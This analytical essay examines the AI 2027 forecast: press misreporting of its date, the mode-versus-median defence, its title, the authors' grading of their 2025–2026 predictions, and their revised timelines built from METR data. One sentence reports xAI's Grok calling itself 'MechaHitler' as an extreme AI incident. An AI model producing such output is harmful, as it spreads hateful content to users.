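Kokotajlo was clearer six weeks later, in Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, but he still used the same words for the scenario's plot and his own forecast. The *New York Times* ran the interview under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Near the start, Kokotajlo said that his current guess was "more like 2028 instead of 2027". But when he explained the scenario soon afterward, he said "we predict" that AI would automate software engineering in early 2027. Alexander did the same in his launch post. He listed the events of 2027 as things that "we think" will happen, and only in the next paragraph added that the team doesn't quite think so.

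Even people who followed the subject closely misunderstood what AI 2027 had predicted. In a LessWrong discussion of *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one sceptic imagined gloating over eggnog at Christmas 2027. Someone replied that "we actually all agree" that timelines are longer than 2027.

In a 2025 forum thread, another reader had argued that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either no chance or a certainty, and that if the date proved wrong, people would use the error to dismiss other warnings about AI. Marcus did this before 2027 began. He concluded from Kokotajlo's later dates that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, "and never was". Those dates don't support so strong a claim. Lifland told Daniel Filan of AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

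Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. This is barely true, because a median of "around 2030" puts the chance of AGI before 2030 slightly below one half.

Krishnan was right that timelines had lengthened in 2025, but Kokotajlo's had shortened by much more in the years before. Transformer made the same point about the field in general, where a decade now counts as a long timeline, although "short" once meant decades.

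### The newspapers' four-year delay

The second round began when the team published its new model at the end of December. The *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had rolled back his timeline, that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and that the new forecast for superintelligence was 2034. The *Irish Examiner* ran the same story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post* also covered the change.

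In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a correction. It said the articles had compared an old mode (the single most likely year) with the output of a new model run at median inputs, and that the *Washington Post* had also used Kokotajlo's new medians in the comparison. Several articles had also attributed the forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the default settings were Lifland's and were labeled as his. Lifland told Filan that journalists had made this mistake because Kokotajlo is better known. The team switched the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

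These objections can be checked by splitting the reported delay in the date of full coding automation into its parts. Lifland said his median for an Automated Coder (AC) was mid-2032, about a year and a half later than the model's output. With his inputs, the model must therefore have given a date around the start of 2031.

| Part of the reported delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story's date was earlier than Kokotajlo's median | March 2027 | Early 2028 | About 1 year |
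| Kokotajlo changed his mind | Early 2028 | Late 2029 | Just under 2 years |
| The newspapers used Lifland's inputs | Late 2029 | About the start of 2031 | Just over 1 year |

Less than half of the delay of nearly four years was a real change in Kokotajlo's view. His view changed somewhat more than the table implies, because the early 2028 date is for a superhuman coder (SC) and the late 2029 date is for an automated coder (AC), which is easier to build. The 2034 date for superintelligence seems to have come from the same default settings, and it was not Kokotajlo's or Lifland's own forecast. Lifland told Filan that his median for superintelligence was probably 2036.

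The journalists had some excuse, though. In the announcement they worked from, the AI Futures Project said that its new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did. That was a fair comparison of the two models, and a delay from 2027 to the early 2030s matches it well. The team also admitted in its correction that the comparison was "tricky" because it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently.

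Its complaint that the *Guardian* had implied confidence in 2027 was too harsh. The article told readers that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, and it quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication. It should have said that all of the authors had longer timelines, but a careful reader would have understood the main point.

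### Was 2027 really the most likely year?

Kokotajlo and colleagues' defense depends on 2027 having been the mode, or single most likely year, and a commenter in a later discussion doubted that their method could identify the mode. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, each following from the last. If a writer picks the most likely length for every step and adds them up, the total is usually too short. Suppose a project has two steps, and each has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. The most likely length of each step is one year, so a scenario built this way would last two years. But the chance of finishing in two years is only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The most likely total is four years, at 33%, because there are three ways to reach it.

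The reply on the team's behalf was that the claim about the mode concerned only the year in which an SC would arrive, which each forecaster had estimated directly. Lifland had made that claim in April 2025, so it was not devised later to answer the objection. The objection still matters for the rest of the story, since nobody has shown that its full sequence of events or its pace was the most likely one. The reply also put the authors' modes at "around 2027-2028", which is slightly less specific than 2027.

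The mode has also moved later. Lifland told Filan that the most likely year for AGI was still around 2028 or 2029, in both his own forecast and Kokotajlo's. The forecast has slipped by a year or two even when the old mode is compared with the new one.

### How the year got into the title

The story was set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median forecast when work began in 2024. By the time his median changed, the team had spent over a year on the project and would have had to rewrite much of it to move the events, so they kept the date partly for convenience. Putting 2027 in the title was a separate decision, which Kokotajlo later described in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

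Yudkowsky said he had shaken his head at the title because he thought it gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term attention. He hadn't objected at the time because he didn't think objecting would change anything. Kokotajlo answered that the team would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had objected. He recalled arguing for "What Superintelligence Looks Like" instead of *AI 2027*.

When somebody asked Kokotajlo what his first choice had been, he looked up the survey that the team had used to pick a name. He had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. He had remembered his preferences more favorably than the survey showed, much as Tetlock found with his experts, but he checked and published the result himself. He had liked "What 2027 Looks Like" because the project grew out of his 2021 story, which he had left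 unfinished at 2026. Colleagues had also persuaded him that the title should be short and contain the year. With hindsight, he thought only his third choice would have been better than "AI 2027". Another participant pointed out that the web address proposed for that choice was superintelligence2027.com, which also contains the year.

Some commenters also defended the title. One thought that no alternative would have drawn as much attention. Another noted that the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like and is mostly about when powerful AI will arrive, so a title without a year would have described it less well. A third argued that if AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the authors, and that if it isn't, "AI 2029" would not have helped. That may be right about the end of 2027, but the dispute began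 in 2025, over a revision of about two years, and a title with a later year or no year would have avoided much of it.

Lifland was less regretful. He told Filan that the name had made people focus on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn 2027 wasn't the median forecast. But he thought many readers had moved in the right direction by coming to believe that AGI could arrive soon.

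### The note of 22 November, and who was right

During the dispute, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the introduction on the *AI 2027* website, marked as an addition and dated 22 November 2025. They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later. They said the paragraph was meant to prevent misunderstandings. It mostly repeats the original footnote in a place where people will read it. The introduction should have included this point in April, when one sentence would have been enough.

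The authors did not invent a defense, but the accusation that they let people believe in 2027 is largely right. They chose a title that they knew would be taken as a date, and a critic told them soon after launch what would happen. A footnote is adequate disclosure for other forecasters, who will look for the median, but not for a vice president or the readers of a newspaper column. However, the authors corrected the impression whenever somebody raised it, and Alexander did so prominently in the subtitle of his launch post.

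The distinction between mode and median is a much stronger defense for Lifland than for Kokotajlo. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was three years after the story's date. Kokotajlo gave nearly even odds of one by the end of 2027, so "he predicted 2027, give or take a year" would be a fair summary of his view.

If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder (SC), a sceptic who gave an SC by then a 5% chance will have thought that outcome 95% likely. Kokotajlo thought it about 50% likely, so the outcome would favour the sceptic over him by 1.9 to 1. The ratio would be only 1.2 to 1 against a forecaster who gave a 20% chance, the lowest figure Lifland reported for any of the authors, and 9.5 to 1 against someone who had been 90% sure of 2027. Many people will judge the authors by something like that last ratio, because they know only the forecast's title.

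## Grading AI 2027's dated predictions

Nobody can check the year in *AI 2027*'s title until the end of 2027, but the scenario also makes smaller predictions with earlier dates. Some are numbers, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, and others describe what AI systems can do or how governments react. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, and their team graded the scenario again in August. They wanted to measure how fast events were moving compared with the scenario, so they could use the result as another way to forecast AI timelines.

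### Turning a late date into a speed

The authors gave each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. At 1x the world is keeping up with the story, and at 0.5x it is moving half as fast. For a level that the world has already reached,

pace = (time from April 2025 to the date in the story) / (time from April 2025 to the real date).

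When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. *AI 2027* predicted valuations of $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so the pace was 2/6, or about one third, of what was predicted. Lifland later gave the authors' own figure as 44%. Counting the months differently could explain the gap, since 1 April to the end of June is three months and 1 April to the end of October is seven, which gives 3/7, or 43%. Over periods this short, reading a date a few weeks differently changes the estimated pace a lot.

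If a measure hasn't reached the predicted level yet, the calculation starts from its current level instead. For example, if a measure has taken nine months to reach the level AI 2027 predicted after three, the pace is again one third of the predicted pace.

At first it was unclear exactly when AI 2027's predictions fell due. In July 2025, wingspan argued in *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* that AI agents were behind the scenario's schedule. Lifland mostly agreed, but said he had meant every number in the text to apply at the end of its period, so "mid 2025" meant the end of August. He admitted that he had never made this clear. His clarification raises the scores because it allows more time to reach each number. He made it before the end of August, so he couldn't have known the final results, though he had just heard that agents were running late.

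### The scores for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged their results by category and found that the world was moving at 58% to 66% of AI 2027's pace. They summarized this as roughly 65%, near the top of the range. Across individual predictions, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%.

| Measure | In the story | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
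| 80% time horizon, against a run of the April model | | | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the curve first published | | | 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| AI's uplift to software research | | About the level the authors had assumed for early 2025 | 0.17 |
| Computing power | | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run | |

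SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 19% of the predicted pace, assuming the predicted rise was a straight line over five months. By the end of December the best score was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI, a gain of 8.9 points in nine months, or 38% of the predicted pace. Grading the same prediction four months later would therefore have doubled its grade, although AI had still not reached 85%.

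Faulty questions probably don't explain the shortfall. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the questions were bad, and found that at least one of the models it had tested could solve 87% of the problems. A reader commenting on the grading told the AI Futures Project that OpenAI had since stopped trusting the benchmark, because of flawed tests and because models had seen some of the solutions in training. Flawed tests would lower scores, but seeing the solutions would raise them.

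The two time-horizon scores use the same METR measurements. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 1.04 by comparing the measurements with a central run of their April 2025 model, chosen from the runs that, like the AI 2027 story, produce a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. They got 0.66 by comparing them with the faulty curve they had first shown readers. They estimated that their newer model would have given a score between the two.

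The 0.66 figure is the right one for holding the authors to what they published, because it uses the curve people saw. The 1.04 figure is a better test of the April model, but still a weak one, because a superexponential run looks fairly ordinary in its first year and climbs mostly later. Matching it in 2025 is therefore little evidence that the steep part will follow. The choice of curve will matter far more at the end of 2026. The run from the April model then reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. A trajectory that the authors built by hand in the newer model to match the story's speed reaches about a working year, or roughly 2,000 hours. An AI model with a horizon of a few hundred hours would be ahead of schedule on the first curve and well behind on the second.

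Uplift scored worst, mainly because the authors decided after METR's trial with programmers that they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. In a hypothetical case, AI 2027 predicts that uplift will rise from 1.2x to 1.4x during 2025, and it actually rises from 1.0x to 1.2x. Uplift grows by as much as predicted, but it ends the year at the predicted starting point, so the pace multiplier is zero. Kokotajlo has said that this is roughly what happened, with uplift growing at about the predicted rate but staying below the predicted level throughout.

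When a reader was surprised by the low score for uplift (how much AI speeds up research), the authors replied that the method was "arguably" unfair to *AI 2027*. But the story's later chapters depend on the size of the speed-up as well as how fast it is growing. Uplift is also the hardest item to measure. The same reader noted that estimates in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, and Lifland has called the authors' own figure an educated guess.

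Computing power grew about as fast as predicted, except possibly for the size of the largest single training run. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had substantially exceeded the run behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies disclose so little about training.

### How a survey of forecasters did on the same year

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast several measures for the end of the year, and Epoch AI later analyzed the 421 responses. AI Digest found most of the respondents through X and its own newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group's views were fairly close to those in *AI 2027*.

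The last column below, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, divides the actual gain over the year by the gain the median respondent expected. Where OpenAI's o3 model had changed the starting scores, gains are measured from the scores after its announcement.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Real gain as a share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
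| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

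The respondents overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* overestimated it too, so its poor score there reflects slow progress on that benchmark more than slow progress in AI generally.

AI 2027 did better on revenue than AI Digest's respondents. It predicted $18 billion for OpenAI alone, more than the respondents expected from three companies together. AI 2027 was written about three months later, and AI Digest had given its respondents an out-of-date starting figure, but these don't explain the whole difference. Epoch AI calculated that someone who started from the right figure and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only $19.2 billion for the three companies.

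Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025's benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. A good score for 2025 is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right about when human-level machines will arrive.

### The descriptive predictions

Lifland and Kokotajlo also quoted the story's text for 2025, commented on each passage, and judged most of it on pace. In the story, companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them much. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, but the product struggled to find regular users. The story also has coding agents starting to transform programming, and by September Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of over $500 million.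 The story was mostly wrong that people would give these agents instructions through Slack or Teams.

AI 2027's clearest error was about competition. It puts its leading company three to nine months ahead of the others, but the authors estimated that the real lead was zero to two months. They also named a possible error on safety. AI 2027 says that by late 2025 AI models no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, but in 2025 xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors had excluded behavior that users deliberately prompted, and Grok's was only partly prompted, so they left the question open.

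The forecasters gave themselves little credit for predicting that companies would train models to follow a written specification, because companies were already doing so when *AI 2027* came out. That is fair, but several of their other correct predictions also extended developments that anyone following AI could see in April 2025.

One reader pointed out that on the April graph, Agent-1, the story's research model of late 2025, has an 80% time horizon between a week and a month of work. No real model was close to that, yet the authors marked most of the sentences about Agent-1 as correct. This is a good objection, because a much weaker system can fit descriptions like "good at many things but great at helping with AI research", so those descriptions are weak evidence about the pace of progress. Another reader had expected the leading company to keep Agent-1 to itself for at least four months,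 whereas the best coding agents now seemed to reach the public within about one month. One of the authors agreed and apologized for forgetting to mention it.

The grade for bioweapons also drew criticism. The authors wrote that AI's bioweapons abilities seemed on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels. A reader replied that the companies had used much more cautious language. Anthropic had said it "could not rule out" that its model needed stricter safeguards, and OpenAI had said it expected upcoming models to reach the higher level. The reader also thought there was little evidence that chatbots could help a novice with laboratory work. Epoch AI's account supports the authors on the first point. It concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 probably did meet the standard for the higher level by the end of the year, which AI Digest's respondents had given only a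 30% chance. The reader's second objection still holds, because a company's risk rating does not measure what a novice can do in a laboratory.

### The August regrade

In July 2026 the authors added a note to the February grading, saying that the pace was closer to 75% based on newer data. In August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* regraded the predictions in full and put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures included and how they were averaged.

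Part of the rise was real, as revenue had pulled further ahead of the story. A few months after the first grading, Lifland said that valuations were also about on trend, near the $1 trillion that the story has for April 2026. If the pace was 65% over the nine months to the end of 2025 and 75% over the sixteen and a half months to mid-August, then the pace during 2026 alone was (0.75 × 16.5 − 0.65 × 9) / 7.5, or about 87%. This figure is rough because the two gradings used different sets of predictions.

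The AI Futures Project thought the descriptions in the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but called the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In the latter, the Chinese Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring chips a high priority. The forecasters said they were not experts on China but would probably have heard if this had happened. The story also placed Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. One version of the August post puts the real gap at about seven months and another at about four, but both call the prediction "basically right".

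In the story, the leading company is also secure by this point against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees, a standard known as SL3. The authors judged that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't deserve that rating because they were not yet secure against current AI agents. They added that the companies might do better if rated only on how well they protect their models from theft.

### Choices that move the score

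The forecasters graded their own predictions, which would normally push a score up. They had little room to be generous about a revenue figure, but much more when deciding whether a sentence was "fairly accurate". Uplift falls in between, because they had to estimate the actual uplift before they could grade the prediction. In February, though, their biggest choice of method lowered their score.

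They based their headline figure of 65% on category averages, which lowered it. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. If those seven averaged 100% of the predicted pace, the other eight must have averaged only 53% to produce the overall mean of 75%. They didn't want half the score to depend on compute because they were much less sure what abilities a given amount of it would produce. That is a good reason, and 65% is a better summary of 2025 than 84%.

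The score was also lower because the forecasters measured uplift from their original estimate, which they no longer believed. If they had measured from their revised estimate, uplift would have been near the predicted pace.

In August they removed predictions that had expired, which probably raised the score. This dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad result on SWE-bench Verified. It also dropped compute predictions for late 2025, most of which had gone well, but with scores averaged by category, removing these would have made less difference. Removing old items makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but a grade of the forecasters should still count their misses, so the February figure remains their grade for 2025.

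The authors made two smaller changes at the same time. They left out the prediction for the leading Chinese company's computing budget because they had too little data, and they estimated uplift separately for public models and models companies use internally. It isn't clear whether each change raised or lowered the total.

AI 2027's biggest numerical error was its forecast of public attention to AI. The survey chosen to track it showed no progress toward the predicted level. After seeing this, the authors wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI did seem much more prominent than a year earlier. Dropping the survey would raise AI 2027's score. The authors reported the result openly and called it their biggest error, and they may be right about the measure, because a person can worry a good deal about AI without naming it as the country's biggest problem. But it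 is hard to imagine them raising the same doubt if the survey result had risen sharply. AI Digest's respondents had also expected much more public concern than the polls found, which suggests that people who follow AI closely tend to overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

### What outsiders concluded

No independent grading covers all the numerical predictions, but several people checked parts of the story. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong post from the autumn of 2025, concluded that the predictions for August had come true in September, "weeks, not months" late. Those predictions were for only five months ahead, so a one-month delay means a pace of 83%, which is closer to 65% than it sounds. The conclusion also fails for SWE-bench Verified, where scores were still four points below the prediction at the end of December, by Epoch AI's figures. It holds up better for OSWorld,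 though the post relied on a successor version of the benchmark and a system that made ten attempts at each task.

sorenj, in *sorenj's shortform*, wrote that the second half of 2025 had felt slower than the story but that METR's measure was still close to on track. One of the readers who commented on the February grading had made his own assessment the previous November. He said he would have put the pace at 75–80%, and thought the authors' lower grade was fair. In 2026 the blogger Zvi, in *AI #181*, wrote that the predictions for that year had "mostly happened". These are impressions, or checks of one or two measures. They do suggest that the authors were not grading themselves more kindly than other people would have.

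### From a pace to a date

The authors then used the pace to work out when the story's later events would happen. Their formula for the Automated Coder (AC), which they place at the start of 2027 in the story, is

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace,

where 2025.25 is the beginning of April 2025. In the story, superintelligence comes at the end of 2027, so the same formula with 2028 in place of 2027 gives its date.

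| Pace | Source of the figure | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | The figure Kokotajlo used in August | End of July 2027 | End of November 2028 |
| 90% | Highest figure, August | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The harshest and most lenient grades give AC dates only about thirteen months apart. How to average the predictions and how to treat expired ones therefore matter less than whether the method works.

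Averaging the measures into a single pace assumes that the world is following the scenario's order of events at a steady fraction of its speed. If that were true, every measure would show about the same pace. In February they ranged from 17% for uplift to slightly over 100% for revenue, so the average doesn't describe any of them well. The measures also differ in importance, because the scenario's 2027 events depend on uplift, and a company can be worth $500 billion without it.

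Lifland and Kokotajlo were aware of some of this. They apply the method only if the world is "roughly on track", which they judge themselves. They also expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly in future. Adjusting for this with their newer model, they moved the start of the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028 and its end from mid-2029 to mid-2030. But this two-year takeoff was about twice as long as Kokotajlo's own median at the time, so even he didn't think one multiplier could fit the whole scenario.

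The miss on "China Wakes Up" is weaker evidence against the scenario's order of events than it looks. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event due between June and August 2026 wouldn't happen until about November 2026 to February 2027, so in August it was behind its original date but still on schedule for the slower pace.

The uplift measure, which had lowered the February score, was ahead of schedule by November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on internal evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of the more informative evidence from the published version. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used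 these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x, a level the AI 2027 scenario doesn't reach until five months later. By the formula they had used for the other measures, that is about 1.26 times the scenario's pace. This estimate of AI's contribution and the one used in February come from different people and don't measure exactly the same thing.

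## The same authors' return to earlier dates in 2026

Forecasters who move their dates later when AI progress is slow should also move them earlier when it is fast, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did three times in 2026. Their revisions that year are harder to compare than those of 2025 because they also changed some measures and assumptions, and in November they put a different milestone first.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
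|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates are medians except in the last row, where all the authors said an SAR would probably arrive during 2027. An SAR is harder to build than an AC because a company would have to prefer an SAR working alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI. Brendan Halstead, a colleague, first published his forecast in August. In January the team gave Lifland's median as mid-2032, but in April it gave that same January median as early 2032, so his first revision may have been slightly larger than the table shows.

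### April: a faster trend and a lower bar

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) came three months after the new model, with the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Its main evidence was METR's time horizons. METR had added longer tasks to its tests and removed flawed ones, and the revised tests showed a faster trend. The post *METR Time Horizons* put it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. New models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Some of the new evidence concerned the past, since the revised tests also showed faster progress in 2025, and both men had lengthened their timelines because of that year's results.

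Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he assumed an AC would need from three working years to one, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Critics look for this kind of change. On a plain exponential trend, it accounts for about six months of the year and a half that his median moved, because going from three years to one removes log₂ 3 = 1.6 doublings at four months each. The other year comes from shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which cuts his January wait of a little under four years by 27%. In his actual model the later doublings are quicker, so the lower requirement probably mattered less than that. Lifland's median moved about as far, and the team listed no such reduction for him.

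Kokotajlo had a reasonable argument for the cut. If a model with a modest time horizon turns out to be very useful, an AC may need a shorter horizon than he had thought. He had applied the same logic in the other direction in February 2025, when he lengthened his timeline because of the gaps between benchmarks and real work. But his impression of a model is not a measurement, and Opus 4.6 shortened his forecast twice, through its score and through his opinion of it.

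The team gave some weight to other evidence. Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release, and some researchers at AI companies were still saying that automated research was close. The authors correctly applied conservation of expected evidence to the researchers' views. They explained that if nobody at the companies had expected an AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt one, so the fact that some people did expect it had to count slightly in favor. The direction of the April move also matched Kokotajlo's December statement that his timelines would shorten if benchmark trends continued at their current pace.

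### August: forecasting from uplift

After the April update, a reader asked the authors what else might change their forecasts. They answered that a solid trend in coding uplift would be significantly better evidence than METR's time horizons, and that revenue might work too. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added methods based on both in August, so the authors had named these measures before knowing what dates they would give.

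The simple version of the uplift model needs three inputs. One is how much AI speeds up coding now, another is how fast that help is growing, and the last is how large the speed-up would be once AI could do all the coding. The model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. (Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1x means that AI is no help at all.) If the present uplift is u, the uplift at AC is U, and the doubling time is d months, the wait is

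d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's inputs were 2x now, a doubling every 5 months, and 20x at AC:

5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

Kokotajlo chose an uplift of 2x as a compromise between very different estimates. METR's study of programmers had found 1.04x to 1.2x but probably underestimated the effect, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4x in an April survey. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labor in general. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The doubling time was about 3.5 months after allowing for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months because he was partly deferring to Greenblatt and Lifland, who thought growth was slower.

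| Inputs | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| AC needs 32x, the full model's figure | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |

Each row after the first changes only one input. The uplift that counts as an AC makes little difference, since raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. The method's weakness is its sensitivity to the estimate of present uplift. METR's highest figure and the Anthropic survey are both supposed to describe present uplift, but they give dates twenty months apart.

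Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027, half a year earlier than the simple calculation, mainly because the full model lets uplift speed up as AI takes over more of the work. He was struck that the methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave basically the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and each method only sets how capable an AC must be. The same model then calculates when AI will reach that level, so any mistake in that calculation would affect all three dates. He also moved the date one month earlier because events had been running at about 75% of *AI 2027*'s pace.

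The team said its timelines had become slightly shorter, which describes Lifland's change better than Kokotajlo's. Between April and August, Kokotajlo's expected wait for an AC fell from about 27 months to 15. Lifland's forecast was still very wide, with a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not come before October 2070. He again set his median later than his model's to allow for unknown mistakes in it, but by less than in 2025, because the new model had been tested more.

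### What METR found at Anthropic

The November update is based mostly on one report. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

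METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. Most of the evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

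Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the analysis is done, and falls to 1.4x if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, and good scores on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work.

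METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

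Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted material that includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and they have some reason to, because METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

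### From 2x to "five months ahead"

Lifland and colleagues published their response five days later. They attributed a 1.7x acceleration to AI. METR's two numbers, a doubling and an 80% share for AI, give about the same figure if the causes of the acceleration multiply (2^0.8 = 1.74). If the causes add, the result is 1.8x.

The range matters more than the choice between those. With the same 80% share, METR's low figure of 1.3x gives an AI speed-up of 1.2x, and its high figure of 3x gives 2.4x. The estimate that includes other companies' models gives 1.3x. The central estimate was startling to the forecasters, but the low end was about what they had assumed for May.

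In *AI 2027*, AI first speeds up progress by 1.7x around April 2027. By then, the company in the story already has AI that can do all of its coding. The real world seems to have reached that speed-up without such an AI, so "five months ahead" applies only to the speed-up and not to the whole scenario.

An overall speed-up of 1.7x implies a much larger speed-up in research labor. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but did not take part in the project, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using METR's doubling. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computers for experiments. In a simple model where labor and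 computers matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. The required speed-up keeps rising because researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner. She estimates around 10x, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about 12x.

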